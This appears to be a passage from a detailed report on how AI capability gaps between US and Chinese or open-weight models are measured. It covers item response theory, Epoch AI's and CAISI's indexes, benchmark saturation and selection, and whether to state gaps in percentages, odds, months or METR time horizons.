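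On a plot of index scores over time, a revision of the index can look like a change in the models. Raschka (2026), who lists the scores in a gallery of model designs, therefore keeps results from different versions of the index separate.

### Item response theory

Average scores can mislead when models are tested on different benchmarks. Suppose model A scores 60 percent on an easy benchmark and model B scores 40 percent on a hard one. A has the higher score, but B may well be the better model.

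Psychologists who design exams developed item response theory (IRT) for this situation. It estimates how able each test-taker is and how hard each question is from the same set of results. CAISI treats models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions. In its model, the chance that model *i* solves task *j* is

*pᵢⱼ* = σ(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*), where σ(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here *θᵢ* is the model's ability and *δⱼ* is the task's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model's chance of success is 50 percent. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that approaches 0 for tasks much too hard for the model and 1 for tasks very easy for it.

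In the example, suppose the easy benchmark's tasks have difficulty −1 and the hard benchmark's have difficulty +1. Model A's 60 percent on the easy benchmark then implies an ability of about −0.6, and model B's 40 percent on the hard one implies about +0.6. Model B therefore has about 3.3 times model A's odds of solving any given task. The difficulties must be estimated from the results of other models that attempted both benchmarks, so the method fails if there are no such models.

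CAISI's procedure has four steps.

1. It collects a grid of results, with a row for each of 35 models and a column for each task in 16 benchmarks. Some of these are older tests such as Humanity's Last Exam, a set of hard academic questions. In its later report on GLM-5.2, CAISI lists six older benchmarks that feed its charts without appearing in the table of current results.
2. It gives each benchmark within a domain equal weight, and each of the five domains equal weight.
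3. It finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the weighted results.
4. It stretches the ability scale so that 400 points equal a tenfold difference in odds, and attaches a 95 percent confidence interval to each model.

The odds of success are *p*/(1 − *p*), which this statistical model sets equal to e^(*θᵢ* − *δⱼ*). When two AI models face the same task, its difficulty cancels out of the ratio of their odds. A 460-point lead therefore multiplies the odds of success by the same factor on every task, 10^(460/400), or about 14. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance at some task, GPT-5.5 should have about 93 percent, and if DeepSeek has 10 percent, GPT-5.5 should have about 61 percent.

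None of the benchmark totals gives an odds ratio that large. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, where the gap is widest, the totals are 71 and 32 percent, an odds ratio of 5.2. Part of the difference arises because totals mix easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of two kinds of task, and the weaker model solves 50 percent of one kind and 1 percent of the other. If the stronger model has 14 times the odds of solving every task, it solves 93 and 12 percent. The totals are then 25.5 percent for the weaker model and 52.8 percent for the stronger one, an odds ratio of only 3.3.

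That effect can't easily explain all of the results, though. The ratio is about 1.3 on FrontierScience and 1.5 on SWE-Bench Verified. If GPT-5.5 had 14 times the odds of solving each task in those benchmarks, the totals could be this close only if both models almost always solved the same tasks and almost always failed the rest. More likely, DeepSeek V4 Pro is further behind at some kinds of work than at others, and 14 is a compromise between the larger and smaller gaps.

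When AI models have attempted the same tasks, CAISI's version of IRT ranks them in the same order as the weighted average. Its only task parameter is difficulty, so an AI model's estimated ability depends only on the weighted total of its results and rises with that total. IRT changes the spacing between the AI models and handles missing results, but it still requires a choice of weights.

*The Scaling Law of Evaluation Failure* (2026) compared plain averages with item response theory (IRT) on simulated data. When models had taken different and unequally hard tests, plain averages ranked them wrongly and IRT recovered the true order. The simulated results were generated from an IRT model, which favours IRT, and the paper leaves a check on real data to future work.

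Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that psychologists built the standard estimation software for exams with many test-takers and few questions, whereas AI benchmarks have few models and very many tasks. They compared four estimation tools in 18,000 simulated conditions based on six benchmarks. The classical tools could become unworkable on large benchmarks, and the faster tools could rank models unreliably when there were few models or the models had similar abilities. CAISI's 35 models are few by the standards of human testing, and frontier models have similar abilities.

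The scores of GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro each have a margin of ±28 points. If the two errors are independent, the interval for the gap runs from about 420 to 500 points, or an odds ratio of 11 to 18. This interval assumes that CAISI's formula is right and covers only sampling error, not the effect of choosing different domains or weights. Dropping the abstract reasoning domain, for example, cuts the gap between the domain averages from 20 points to under 17.

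### Epoch AI's index

Epoch AI's index starts from whole benchmark scores instead of individual tasks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the expected score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

score = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

*C_m* is the model's capability, the index itself, and *D_b* is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope *α_b* is how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level. Epoch AI estimates almost the same difficulty, about 145.4 on the index, for WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and for the ARC-AGI puzzles. But the slope is 0.08 for WeirdML and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, so a model must gain about 35 index points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

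The input is a table of scores by model and benchmark, with many empty cells. To be included, a model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent after adjustment, so near-perfect scores don't help it qualify. Once it qualifies, all its scores count. The fit estimates each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty, slope and noise level together. It doesn't use release dates, company names or computing budgets, which could build a capability gap into the result.

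The method is Bayesian, so it starts from wide ranges of plausible values and narrows them to those that agree with the scores. The published index is the mean of the resulting distribution, and the 90 percent credible interval runs from its 5th to its 95th percentile. Given the statistical model and the data, the true value has a 90 percent chance of lying in that interval. The two anchor models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them. Like CAISI's interval, this one assumes the S-curve is correct and doesn't account for benchmarks that nobody has built.

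Epoch AI sets no domain weights. A benchmark's influence depends on its slope, its noise and how many similar benchmarks the index includes, so adding many new coding tests shifts the index towards coding. *Position* (2025), a paper on what evaluations assume about capability, explains that two AI models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates if they fail on questions with different slopes. Switching from averages to a statistical model with slopes changes the definition of capability as well as the arithmetic.

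### Saturated benchmarks

A benchmark is saturated when the top models all score near the maximum, which is the flat upper end of the formula's S-curve. A tenfold increase in the odds of a correct answer raises a model's score from 50 to 91 percent, but from 97 to only 99.7 percent. On the 30 problems of OTIS-AIME 2025, the increase from 97 to 99.7 percent amounts to less than one problem.

Saturated tests shrink the average gap, so a follower model looks closer on an old set of benchmarks than on a new one. Removing them widens the gap. Artificial Analysis dropped IFBench, a test of following instructions, in June 2026 because it no longer separated the best models. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA-Diamond and gave more weight to test sets that developers can't see. CAISI kept GPQA-Diamond in its July report on GLM-5.2.

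IRT partly corrects for the way score gaps shrink near 100 percent, because it works with odds. On GPQA-Diamond, CAISI's more precise figures are 95.5 percent for GPT-5.5 and 90.4 percent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. That is a gap of 5 points, but DeepSeek makes more than twice as many errors, and the odds ratio is about 2.3. The 7-point gap on SWE-Bench Verified gives an odds ratio of only 1.5. Near the maximum, however, IRT's estimate depends on a handful of questions, some of which may have wrong answer keys.

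Tests that are too hard cause a similar problem at the bottom of the curve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind Epoch AI's index, warns that its method probably overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because hardly any model has scored well on them yet. The early gap on such a benchmark can also be misleadingly small, because frontier and follower models both score close to zero.

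In Artificial Analysis's comparison of April 2026 models, the open-weight models were much further behind on the hardest tests than on the overall index. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the top three open-weight models scored 4 to 12 percent, while GPT-5.5 scored 27 percent. On difficult command-line tasks, they scored 43 to 46 percent, compared with 61 percent for GPT-5.5. The best open-weight model trailed by only 6 points on the index because the index also included tests that separated the models less.

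### Who chooses the benchmarks

According to CAISI, DeepSeek's published results put V4 Pro about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI's own suite put it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The lag implied by CAISI's suite is therefore about four times as long.

Anyone can reproduce much of this disagreement from CAISI's table alone. Opus 4.6 leads by 14, 16 and 17 points on three of the nine benchmarks. On the other six, the two models are about even, as DeepSeek's results suggested, with DeepSeek V4 Pro averaging 87.8 percent and Opus 4.6 averaging 87.2. A developer who reported mostly science, mathematics and standard coding tests could honestly describe the two models as equals.

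Outsiders have grounds to question CAISI's result as well. CAISI wrote and scores PortBench, which is private, so no one else can check whether its tasks suit American models. As of May, CAISI had not published a full description of the benchmark or the statistical method it used. DeepSeek's score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, the test with the widest gap, is also partly an estimate. CAISI ran the model on some of the 285 challenges and used IRT to predict the other results from each challenge's difficulty and the model's ability. This is the only score in the July table without an error margin.

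With domains weighted equally, a 5-point error in the imputed score changes the overall gap by only 1 point. If DeepSeek had matched Opus 4.6's 46 percent, GPT-5.5 would lead by 17.2 points instead of 20.

CAISI's main reply to concerns about selection is that it fixed its suite in advance, without regard to results. That supports the overall score, but not the chart contrasting CAISI's findings with DeepSeek's, because CAISI's side of the chart shows benchmarks on which the model lagged. CAISI also ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on its own servers with the developer's recommended settings and reproduced the developer's score on GPQA-Diamond, so a faulty installation is unlikely. But GPQA-Diamond is a question-and-answer test, and two of the three large gaps came from tasks in which the model works through a software agent. CAISI used the same agent and budget for every model, which is fair, though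 a different agent might have suited DeepSeek better. The 33-point gap on ARC-AGI-2 is harder to attribute to CAISI's choices, because the ARC Prize Foundation built that test.

PortBench's tasks are secret so that developers can't train on them, and follower models do seem to do worse on tasks their developers haven't seen. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, eight private and nine public, measured how far open-weight models trailed closed ones. It set score thresholds for each benchmark, usually 5 percentage points apart, and recorded how long after the first closed model an open one reached each threshold. Open models were roughly 8 to 10 months behind on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months behind on the public ones.

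Contamination may explain the larger gap on private benchmarks, as may training aimed at familiar types of question. But the comparison has weaknesses. All three of its reasoning benchmarks were private, so the effect of secrecy is hard to separate from that of subject matter. Testers of private benchmarks often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower scores. OpenAI had access to part of one private benchmark, FrontierMath, which could have raised the closed models' scores. The analysts also left most decisions about which thresholds to count to Claude Opus 4.7, an AI model, and overruled it in some cases. Each of these problems would exaggerate the private gap or obscure its cause, but together they probably don't explain all of a nearly twofold difference.

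An independent index can still give a figure close to the developer's. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a web page that tracks the Artificial Analysis index, puts DeepSeek V4 Pro 2.2 months behind, level with Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6. Epoch AI estimates a four-month lag for open-weight models as a group. CAISI's eight months is at the upper end of these estimates, as would be expected from a suite that has large gaps on unseen and agentic tasks and weights both heavily.

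Developers' own scores add another bias. *Close, But How Close?* (2026), from the AI safety research programme SPAR, compared 194 cases in which a developer and an outside tester had both reported a model's score on the same benchmark. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average (95 percent interval 3.5 to 6.6). The bias did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers (*p* = 0.29), but that doesn't prove it is equal. If it is equal, it cancels out when both sides report their own scores. But when a table compares a follower's self-reported score with an independent test of the frontier model, the reported gap shrinks by about 5 points.

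SPAR also measured the overall gap between American and Chinese models in March 2026. The gap ranged from 1.4 to 6.8 percent across three metrics. Most pairings of the 447 models and 291 benchmarks had no score, so each metric uses a different share of the data.

### Whether one scale is enough

CAISI and Epoch AI both assume that a single number can describe a model's ability. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs, where 1 means both benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

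Part of the agreement between benchmarks comes from comparing models of very different ages. A model from 2026 beats one from 2023 at almost everything, so almost any two benchmarks will rank them in the same order. Epoch AI points out that this inflates the correlations between benchmarks that cover long periods. Comparisons between countries usually involve models released within a few months of each other, and benchmark rankings agree less for those models.

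Epoch AI also looked for patterns that a single scale would miss. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first combination gave every benchmark a positive weight and explained about half of the variation. The second explained much less, and gave positive weights to tasks in which models act as agents and negative weights to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on the second combination were all versions of Anthropic's Claude.

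The second pattern was only borderline significant, but if it is real, laboratories can specialise. The analysis contrasts a "deep" world, in which one underlying ability improves every skill, with a "contingent" one, in which developers must develop each skill separately. In a contingent world, the overall gap depends on which skills the suite tests. DeepSeek V4 Pro's results fit this, with a gap of 2 points in mathematics and 39 in cyber. Earlier studies disagree about the number of dimensions. The *ADELE technical blog* cites two from 2023, one that found three dimensions (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) and one that found only one.

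Another group of researchers rebuilt Epoch AI's index in 2026 with four scales instead of one, and added human test-takers. They named the scales fluid intelligence, scientific knowledge and reasoning, agentic capabilities, and legacy question-answering (mostly old, saturated tests). The four scales predicted left-out scores much better than a single scale did. Including humans probably accounts for part of that improvement, since most people find abstract puzzles easy and graduate-level science impossible, while models show the opposite pattern.

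The extra scales also make the estimates less certain. Only 6 percent of the cells in the data had a score, and repeated fits reached different solutions until the researchers added assumptions, such as that each new release in a model family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of ten runs placed the human groups differently. Four capability gaps would describe the difference between two countries better than one, but each would be estimated from much less data.

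Gregory Lewis raises a more basic objection in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. He accepts that benchmarks can usually show which model is better, but doubts that they can show by how much. In Epoch AI's index, the assumed S-curve determines how many points separate a score of 27 percent from one of 88 percent, and other curves can fit the data just as well. Benchmarks also change along with the models, because their makers design them to separate current models. Lewis finds that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about one and a half times those of earlier ones. If that has distorted the scale, an 8-point gap in 2026 may not be the same size as one in 2023.

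CAISI's formula has a clearer unit because it has no slope, so a given lead means the same odds ratio on every task in the pool. This holds only if all tasks separate strong from weak models equally sharply, which is doubtful given how much the odds ratios vary across CAISI's nine benchmarks. Lewis adds that even then, the result would be the odds of answering benchmark questions correctly, and nobody knows how those translate into usefulness. GPT-5.5's 14-fold lead in odds over DeepSeek V4 Pro therefore doesn't make it 14 times as capable in any everyday sense.

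Lewis concedes that the overall pattern is more robust than the index's units. When he replaces each model's index score with its rank, the two versions correlate at about 0.97. A single scale is therefore most reliable for ordering models whose scores are far apart and least reliable for measuring the small gaps that headlines tend to report.

A combined index can also compare models that have never taken the same test. Ho and colleagues placed 179 models on one scale using only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of model and benchmark. To check whether the scale reflected more than the benchmarks used to build it, they compared it with METR's time horizons, which come from a separate set of timed tasks. The index explained 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of the horizons, compared with a median of 62 percent for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough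 data for the same comparison.

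## Stating the gap in percentages, odds or months

A publisher with one score for each group still has to choose a unit for the difference. The most quoted percentage gap of 2026 is poorly supported, although percentages look like the simplest choice.

### What the 2.7 percent is a percentage of

Stanford HAI calculated its figure of 2.7 percent by dividing the best American model's 39-point lead on the Arena in March 2026 by the best Chinese model's rating of 1,464. Dividing by the American model's rating would have given 2.6 percent.

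The Arena works out its ratings much as chess federations do. If two models have ratings *A* and *B*, the expected share of votes for the first is

1 / (1 + 10^((*B* − *A*)/400))

The formula uses only the difference between the ratings, so the Arena's operators could add 1,000 points to every rating without changing any prediction. The American lead would then be 39 points out of 2,464, or 1.6 percent. If they subtracted 1,000 points instead, it would be 8.4 percent. Lewis, who doubts that any measure of AI capability has a meaningful unit, compares a good scale to Celsius, on which each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. But percentage comparisons don't work even in Celsius, because 20 degrees isn't twice as hot as 10, and Arena ratings have the same problem.

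A lead in points is better stated as the share of votes the rating formula predicts. With a lead of 39 points, the American model should win about 56 percent of the votes that pick a winner, which is odds of 1.25 to 1. When DeepSeek came within 5 points of the American leader in early 2025, the leader should have won only 50.7 percent. A year later DeepSeek was 79 points behind, and the leader should have won 61 percent.

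A 400-point difference in CAISI's aggregate scores also means a tenfold change in odds, but the odds are of solving a task rather than winning a vote. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over DeepSeek V4 Pro is 58 percent of DeepSeek's score and 37 percent of GPT-5.5's. CAISI is right to publish neither percentage, since both depend on where the scale's zero is set.

Bloomberg Intelligence's figures are harder to interpret. China Daily reported them as a gap of 15 percent early in 2026, 9 percent in May and 3 percent in October. These are almost certainly not percentages of Arena ratings. Nine percent of the Chinese rating would be about 130 points, or a 68 percent win rate, but the Arena lead had been 39 points two months earlier.

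The percentage is more likely to come from an index that runs from 0 to 100, in which case it depends on the version of the index. Artificial Analysis's June revision put DeepSeek V4 Pro 20 percent behind GPT-5.5 instead of 13, although neither model had changed. A fall from 15 percent to 3 would be a real change on any fixed scale, but a reader would need to know which scale was used and whether it stayed the same from one month to the next.

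### Percentages of a pass rate

Pass rates have a true zero, so percentages of them are meaningful, but the same gap can look very different depending on what the publisher divides by. The table compares Opus 4.8 with GLM-5.2 on two benchmarks from CAISI's July report.

| Way of stating the gap | ExploitBench | SWE-Bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Scores (Opus 4.8, GLM-5.2) | 38.1, 21.4 | 87.1, 75.3 |
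| Difference in percentage points | 16.7 | 11.8 |
| GLM-5.2's score is lower by | 44% | 14% |
| Opus 4.8's score is higher by | 78% | 16% |
| GLM-5.2 loses more points by | 27% | 91% |
| Ratio of the odds | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The hacking gap looks several times larger than the software gap when counted by successes, but the software gap is more than three times the hacking gap when counted by failures. The odds ratio is almost the same for both gaps because it treats successes and failures symmetrically. Odds are therefore the most consistent of these units, though few readers can picture a gap of "2.2 times the odds". A buyer who has to pay someone to fix every failed task will care more about the 91 percent gap in failures.

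### How Epoch AI counts the months

A gap stated in months doesn't depend on where the scale starts. To say that a Chinese model matches an American model from December, an evaluator only needs to know which of the two scored higher. Stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change the gap as long as the models stay in the same order. This is an advantage because rankings are the most reliable thing an index produces.

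Epoch AI's comparison of the United States and China works like this:

1. It builds each country's running frontier on its index.
2. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model so far.
3. It finds the last day on which the leading American model was no better than that. Scores within one point count as equal.
4. The time since then is the lag for that day.
5. It averages the lags over all days.

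By this measure, the gap has averaged 7 months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14. The longest gap was for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023 and no Chinese model passed until May 2024.

Between releases, the lag grows by one day every day. On 17 December 2025 the best Chinese model was Qwen3-Max, with 145.28 points. The first American model more than a point above it was o3, released on 16 April, so China was eight months behind. When Epoch AI recalculated its index in 2026, the best Chinese model of that date became DeepSeek-V3.2, 0.8 points below o3. Under the one-point rule the two are level, so the lag is counted from the next American record, which was set no later than 7 August, when GPT-5 came out. The lag for the same day could then be as short as 4.3 months. A change of less than a point in the scores can therefore change the lag by months, because the American record rises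 in steps and the Chinese score can fall just above or just below the cutoff for matching one.

Epoch AI used a looser test of equality to compare open-weight models with closed ones. It bootstrapped its index, refitting it to sets of scores drawn at random, with repeats, from the real benchmark scores. An open model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5 percent of the refits. By this test, the average lag from 1 January to 28 May 2026 was four months. It would have been six months if Epoch had required the open model's main estimate to be higher.

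The looser test favours followers with uncertain scores, because they can more easily beat a better model in 5 percent of the refits. Epoch AI had earlier found a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025, so open models may have fallen slightly further behind. But the change is only one month, half the effect of the matching rule, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

Epoch AI likens its average gap of 8 index points to the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI took eight and a half months to cover. The same 8 points can therefore be stated as four, six, or eight and a half months. The longest figure is the time one company needed to gain the points. The two shorter figures also depend on other companies' releases and the rule for calling two models equal.

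### Nearest model or trend line

CAISI states a model's lag as the number of months between the release dates of the model and an earlier one it considers "similar". It matched GLM-5.2 to GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cyber tasks, which makes the lags 6.1 and 4.3 months. CAISI gives no numerical threshold for "similar".

CAISI's charts also allow a different way of measuring the lag. CAISI fits a straight trend line to each country's record-setting models and shades the region of plausible straight trends around it at the 95 percent level. The lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines.

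If the lines are *g* points apart and the frontier rises by *s* points a month, then

backward-looking lag = *g* / *s* of the frontier

This is how long ago the frontier had the ability that the follower has now. A forward-looking lag is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier, so the same gap has to go over the follower's own speed:

forward-looking lag = *g* / *s* of the follower

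The two are equal only if both sides improve at the same speed. The first describes the past and the second is a forecast.

A trend line smooths out the steps that caused trouble in December 2025. On Epoch AI's scores for 17 December, the fitted lines were 5.8 points apart, and American records had been rising by about a point a month, which gives a lag of a little under six months. Matching gives eight months. The trend-line lag is shorter because the Chinese line keeps rising between records. On the day a strong Chinese model comes out, matching usually gives the shorter lag, because it uses only the new model's score, while the trend line is also fitted to earlier, weaker models.

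### Kimi K3 in July 2026

Moonshot AI announced its Kimi K3 model on 16 July 2026, and the company's own benchmark results suggested that China had caught up. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), an analysis on the newsletter site Substack, applied both methods to two indexes and gave the lags in months.

| Method | Artificial Analysis's index | Epoch AI's index |
|---|---|---|
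| Nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Trend lines | 2.9 | 6.1 |
| Forward-looking, Moonshot AI's own trend | – | 8.6 |
| Forward-looking, Z.ai's own trend | – | 8.8 |
| Forward-looking, trend of all Chinese records | – | 11 |

Every row is a defensible answer to "how far behind is China?", and the largest is about nine times the smallest.

The ranges in the first row come from the two American models on either side of Kimi K3. On Artificial Analysis's index, these were Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, released 49 and 37 days before Kimi K3. On Epoch AI's index, they were GPT-5.3 Codex from early February and GPT-5.4 Pro from early March.

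The choice of index matters more here than the choice of method. Artificial Analysis gives 58 percent of its weight to agent and coding tasks, by the commentator's count, and Kimi K3 was strong on those. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, it was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. The commentator first predicted that Kimi K3 would score 158.3 on Epoch AI's index, based on its Artificial Analysis score and the relationship between the two indexes for earlier models. The first real benchmark results gave 155.5. At the 14 points a year that the analysis estimates for OpenAI, the 2.8-point difference equals more than two months of progress.

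That 155.5 is the commentator's preliminary calculation, with a 90 percent interval of 153.9 to 158.2. Based on Epoch AI's May scores for American models, if Kimi K3's true score was at the bottom of that interval, the first American model to beat it was GPT-5.2 Pro, seven months earlier. If it was at the top, the first was GPT-5.5, less than three months earlier. The published bracket of 4.4 to 5.3 months treats Kimi K3's score as exact, so it leaves out this uncertainty even though it looks like a margin of error.

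The commentator prefers the trend lines, which treat both countries alike and show whether the gap is growing. He concedes that they depend on the type of curve and hide any sudden break in the trend. If Kimi K3 was such a break, its predecessors lower the Chinese trend line and the 6.1-month estimate is too long, but one model isn't enough to tell whether it was.

The forward-looking figures need more care than the others. They estimate when Moonshot AI will match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the commentator scores at 161 points by converting from Anthropic's own version of the index. He forecasts that Moonshot AI will reach that score on 23 December 2026, and he counts 8.6 months from Mythos Preview's limited release on 7 April. The wait is 5.3 months if counted from Kimi K3's announcement in July, and almost ten if counted from 24 February, when Anthropic's staff could first use a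 version of Mythos Preview.

The forecasts are also inconsistent with each other. The trend of all Chinese records reaches 161 points in March 2027, more than two months after the separate trends of Moonshot AI and Z.ai do. A country can't reach a score later than its own laboratories, so at least one of these trends must be wrong. The laboratories' trends probably rise too steeply, because these two companies stand out for having improved fastest, or the national trend may give too much weight to earlier, slower progress. On Artificial Analysis's index, the national trends cross, with China overtaking the United States in late 2027, but on Epoch AI's index they never cross.

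### Time horizons

The third common unit is METR's time horizon, usually the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) proposed it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* as a way to express AI ability in human terms.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's 50 percent horizon. METR pays skilled people to do each task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length. It then runs the model six times on every task and fits an S-shaped curve to the chance of success against task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent. The model doesn't necessarily have an even chance on each task of that length. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, and METR found that it always succeeded on about a third of the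 tasks of similar length, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

Time has a true zero, so ratios of horizons make sense, and a fourfold gap is a fourfold gap in minutes or in days. Converting the ratio to months takes one more number, the doubling time, which is how long frontier horizons take to double:

lag in months = doubling time × log₂(ratio)

A follower with a quarter of the frontier's horizon is two doublings behind. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months, so the follower would be about 7.2 months behind. The next table applies other estimates of the doubling time to the same fourfold gap.

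| Estimate of the doubling time | Months to double | Fourfold gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| METR's original estimate | 7.0 | 14.0 |
| Whole series, January 2026 | 6.5 | 12.9 |
| Models since 2023, old set of tasks | 5.4 | 10.9 |
| Models since 2023, new set of tasks | 4.3 | 8.6 |
| November 2026 | 3.6 | 7.2 |

The middle rows come from METR (2026), which reported in January how its estimates changed when it enlarged its set of tasks. For models since 2023, the new tasks alone shorten the lag by more than two months.

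If the ratio between the frontier's and the follower's task lengths stays fixed, the gap in months shrinks when progress speeds up. A follower can therefore appear to be catching up in months even though its performance relative to the frontier hasn't changed. Conversely, a constant lag in months means a growing capability gap during acceleration. If a follower stays seven months behind while the doubling time falls from 7 months to 3.6, the frontier's tasks go from twice as long as the follower's to almost four times as long.

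If growth in time horizons slowed later, the same gap would again equal more months. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post written after the January update, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. METR's November estimate shows no such slowdown yet.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how fast the company's models were improving. Its main result, as summarised in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), was that capabilities had been advancing about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before. The interval was 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate closely.

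If Anthropic's progress on the index has roughly doubled in speed, each point now represents about half as much time as it used to. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a forum comment on METR's chart, converts a difference of 1.6 to 1.7 points between two Anthropic models into three weeks, at 29 points a year. At half that speed, the same difference would equal six weeks.

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used time horizons to compare open and closed models. It fitted trends to METR's data in September and put open models about 4.4 months behind. It reports that closed models' task lengths were 1.74 times those of open models, with doubling times of 3.9 months for open models and 5.5 for closed ones. The 4.4 months is a backward-looking lag, which uses the closed models' doubling time (5.5 × log₂(1.74) = 4.4). The forward-looking lag uses the open models' doubling time and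 is only 3.1 months. If closed models were doubling every 3.6 months, as METR estimated two months later, the same ratio would give a backward-looking lag of 2.9 months.

METR's time horizons are less certain than their growth rate. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data while allowing for uncertainty in the human task times. Doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for gaps between models, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor leaves the ratio between two models' horizons unchanged.

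The long end of the scale is a bigger concern. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Frontier models had reached that range, so the frontier figure in a ratio was the uncertain one. By November METR had harder tasks and put the best public models at up to 27 hours. METR also doesn't measure every model. Between November 2025 and May 2026 it added nine American models to its list and only one Chinese model, Kimi K2 Thinking.

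### Moving from 50 to 80 percent

METR also publishes 80 percent horizons, which suit users who need a model to work most of the time. They are shorter for every model, but not by the same factor. If *β* is the steepness of a model's fitted curve, then

80 percent horizon = 50 percent horizon × e^(−1.39/*β*)

where 1.39 is the natural logarithm of 4, the odds at 80 percent. Two models with equally steep curves have the same ratio at both levels. If the follower's curve is flatter, its horizon falls further and the gap widens.

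OpenAI's o3 and the May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 are such a case in METR's data from mid-2025. Horizons are in minutes, with 95 percent intervals.

| | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92 (46 to 169) | 20 (7 to 46) |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 31 (13 to 64) | 3.8 (1.1 to 11) |
| Ratio | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| First American model to match DeepSeek | o1, December 2024 | o1-preview, September 2024 |
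| Lag at DeepSeek's release | 5.7 months | 8.5 months |

DeepSeek is three times behind on the 50 percent horizon and more than five times behind on the 80 percent horizon, and its lag grows by almost three months. Pass^k has a similar effect because it also favors models that succeed consistently. The newer DeepSeek-R1 has a slightly shorter 80 percent horizon than the January version (3.8 minutes against 4.3), although its 50 percent horizon is longer. The intervals are so wide that this could easily be chance. METR also spent only about one working day per model on getting the best performance out of the DeepSeek and Qwen models, less than it spent on some earlier models, which may have lowered DeepSeek's horizons at both levels.

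Another reason to distrust the larger ratio, 5.4, is that it probably exaggerates how far apart the two models were. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time, and found that difficulty hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Both 80 percent horizons in the table, 3.8 and 20 minutes, fall in this range, where a small difference in ability produces a large difference in minutes. The 50 percent horizons lie above it, so their ratio is a better guide.

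METR says that the trends at 50 and 80 percent are very similar, and expects the same at higher levels. These trends describe how fast the frontier advances over many models, so the gap between any two particular models may still differ between the two levels.

### Estimates from autumn 2026

On 1 September, Mozilla found a five-point gap between the best closed and best open models on Epoch AI's index, down from the eight-point average Epoch AI had found for January to May. Epoch AI's October estimate of a six-to-seven-month gap covers only hacking ability.

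The newest estimate, dated 3 December, comes from Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), which uses Artificial Analysis's Progress Index to put models from different years on a common scale. For each open-weight model, Raschka counted back from the day its weights became public to the first day a publicly available closed model reached the same score.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
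|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta (US) | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI (China) | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI (China) | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon (US) | 175 |

Kimi K3's lag of 95 days, about three months, is twice the nearest-model lag that the Substack commentator found on Artificial Analysis's other index. Raschka dates a model from the release of its weights, not its announcement, which can add days, and the two indexes combine different tests.

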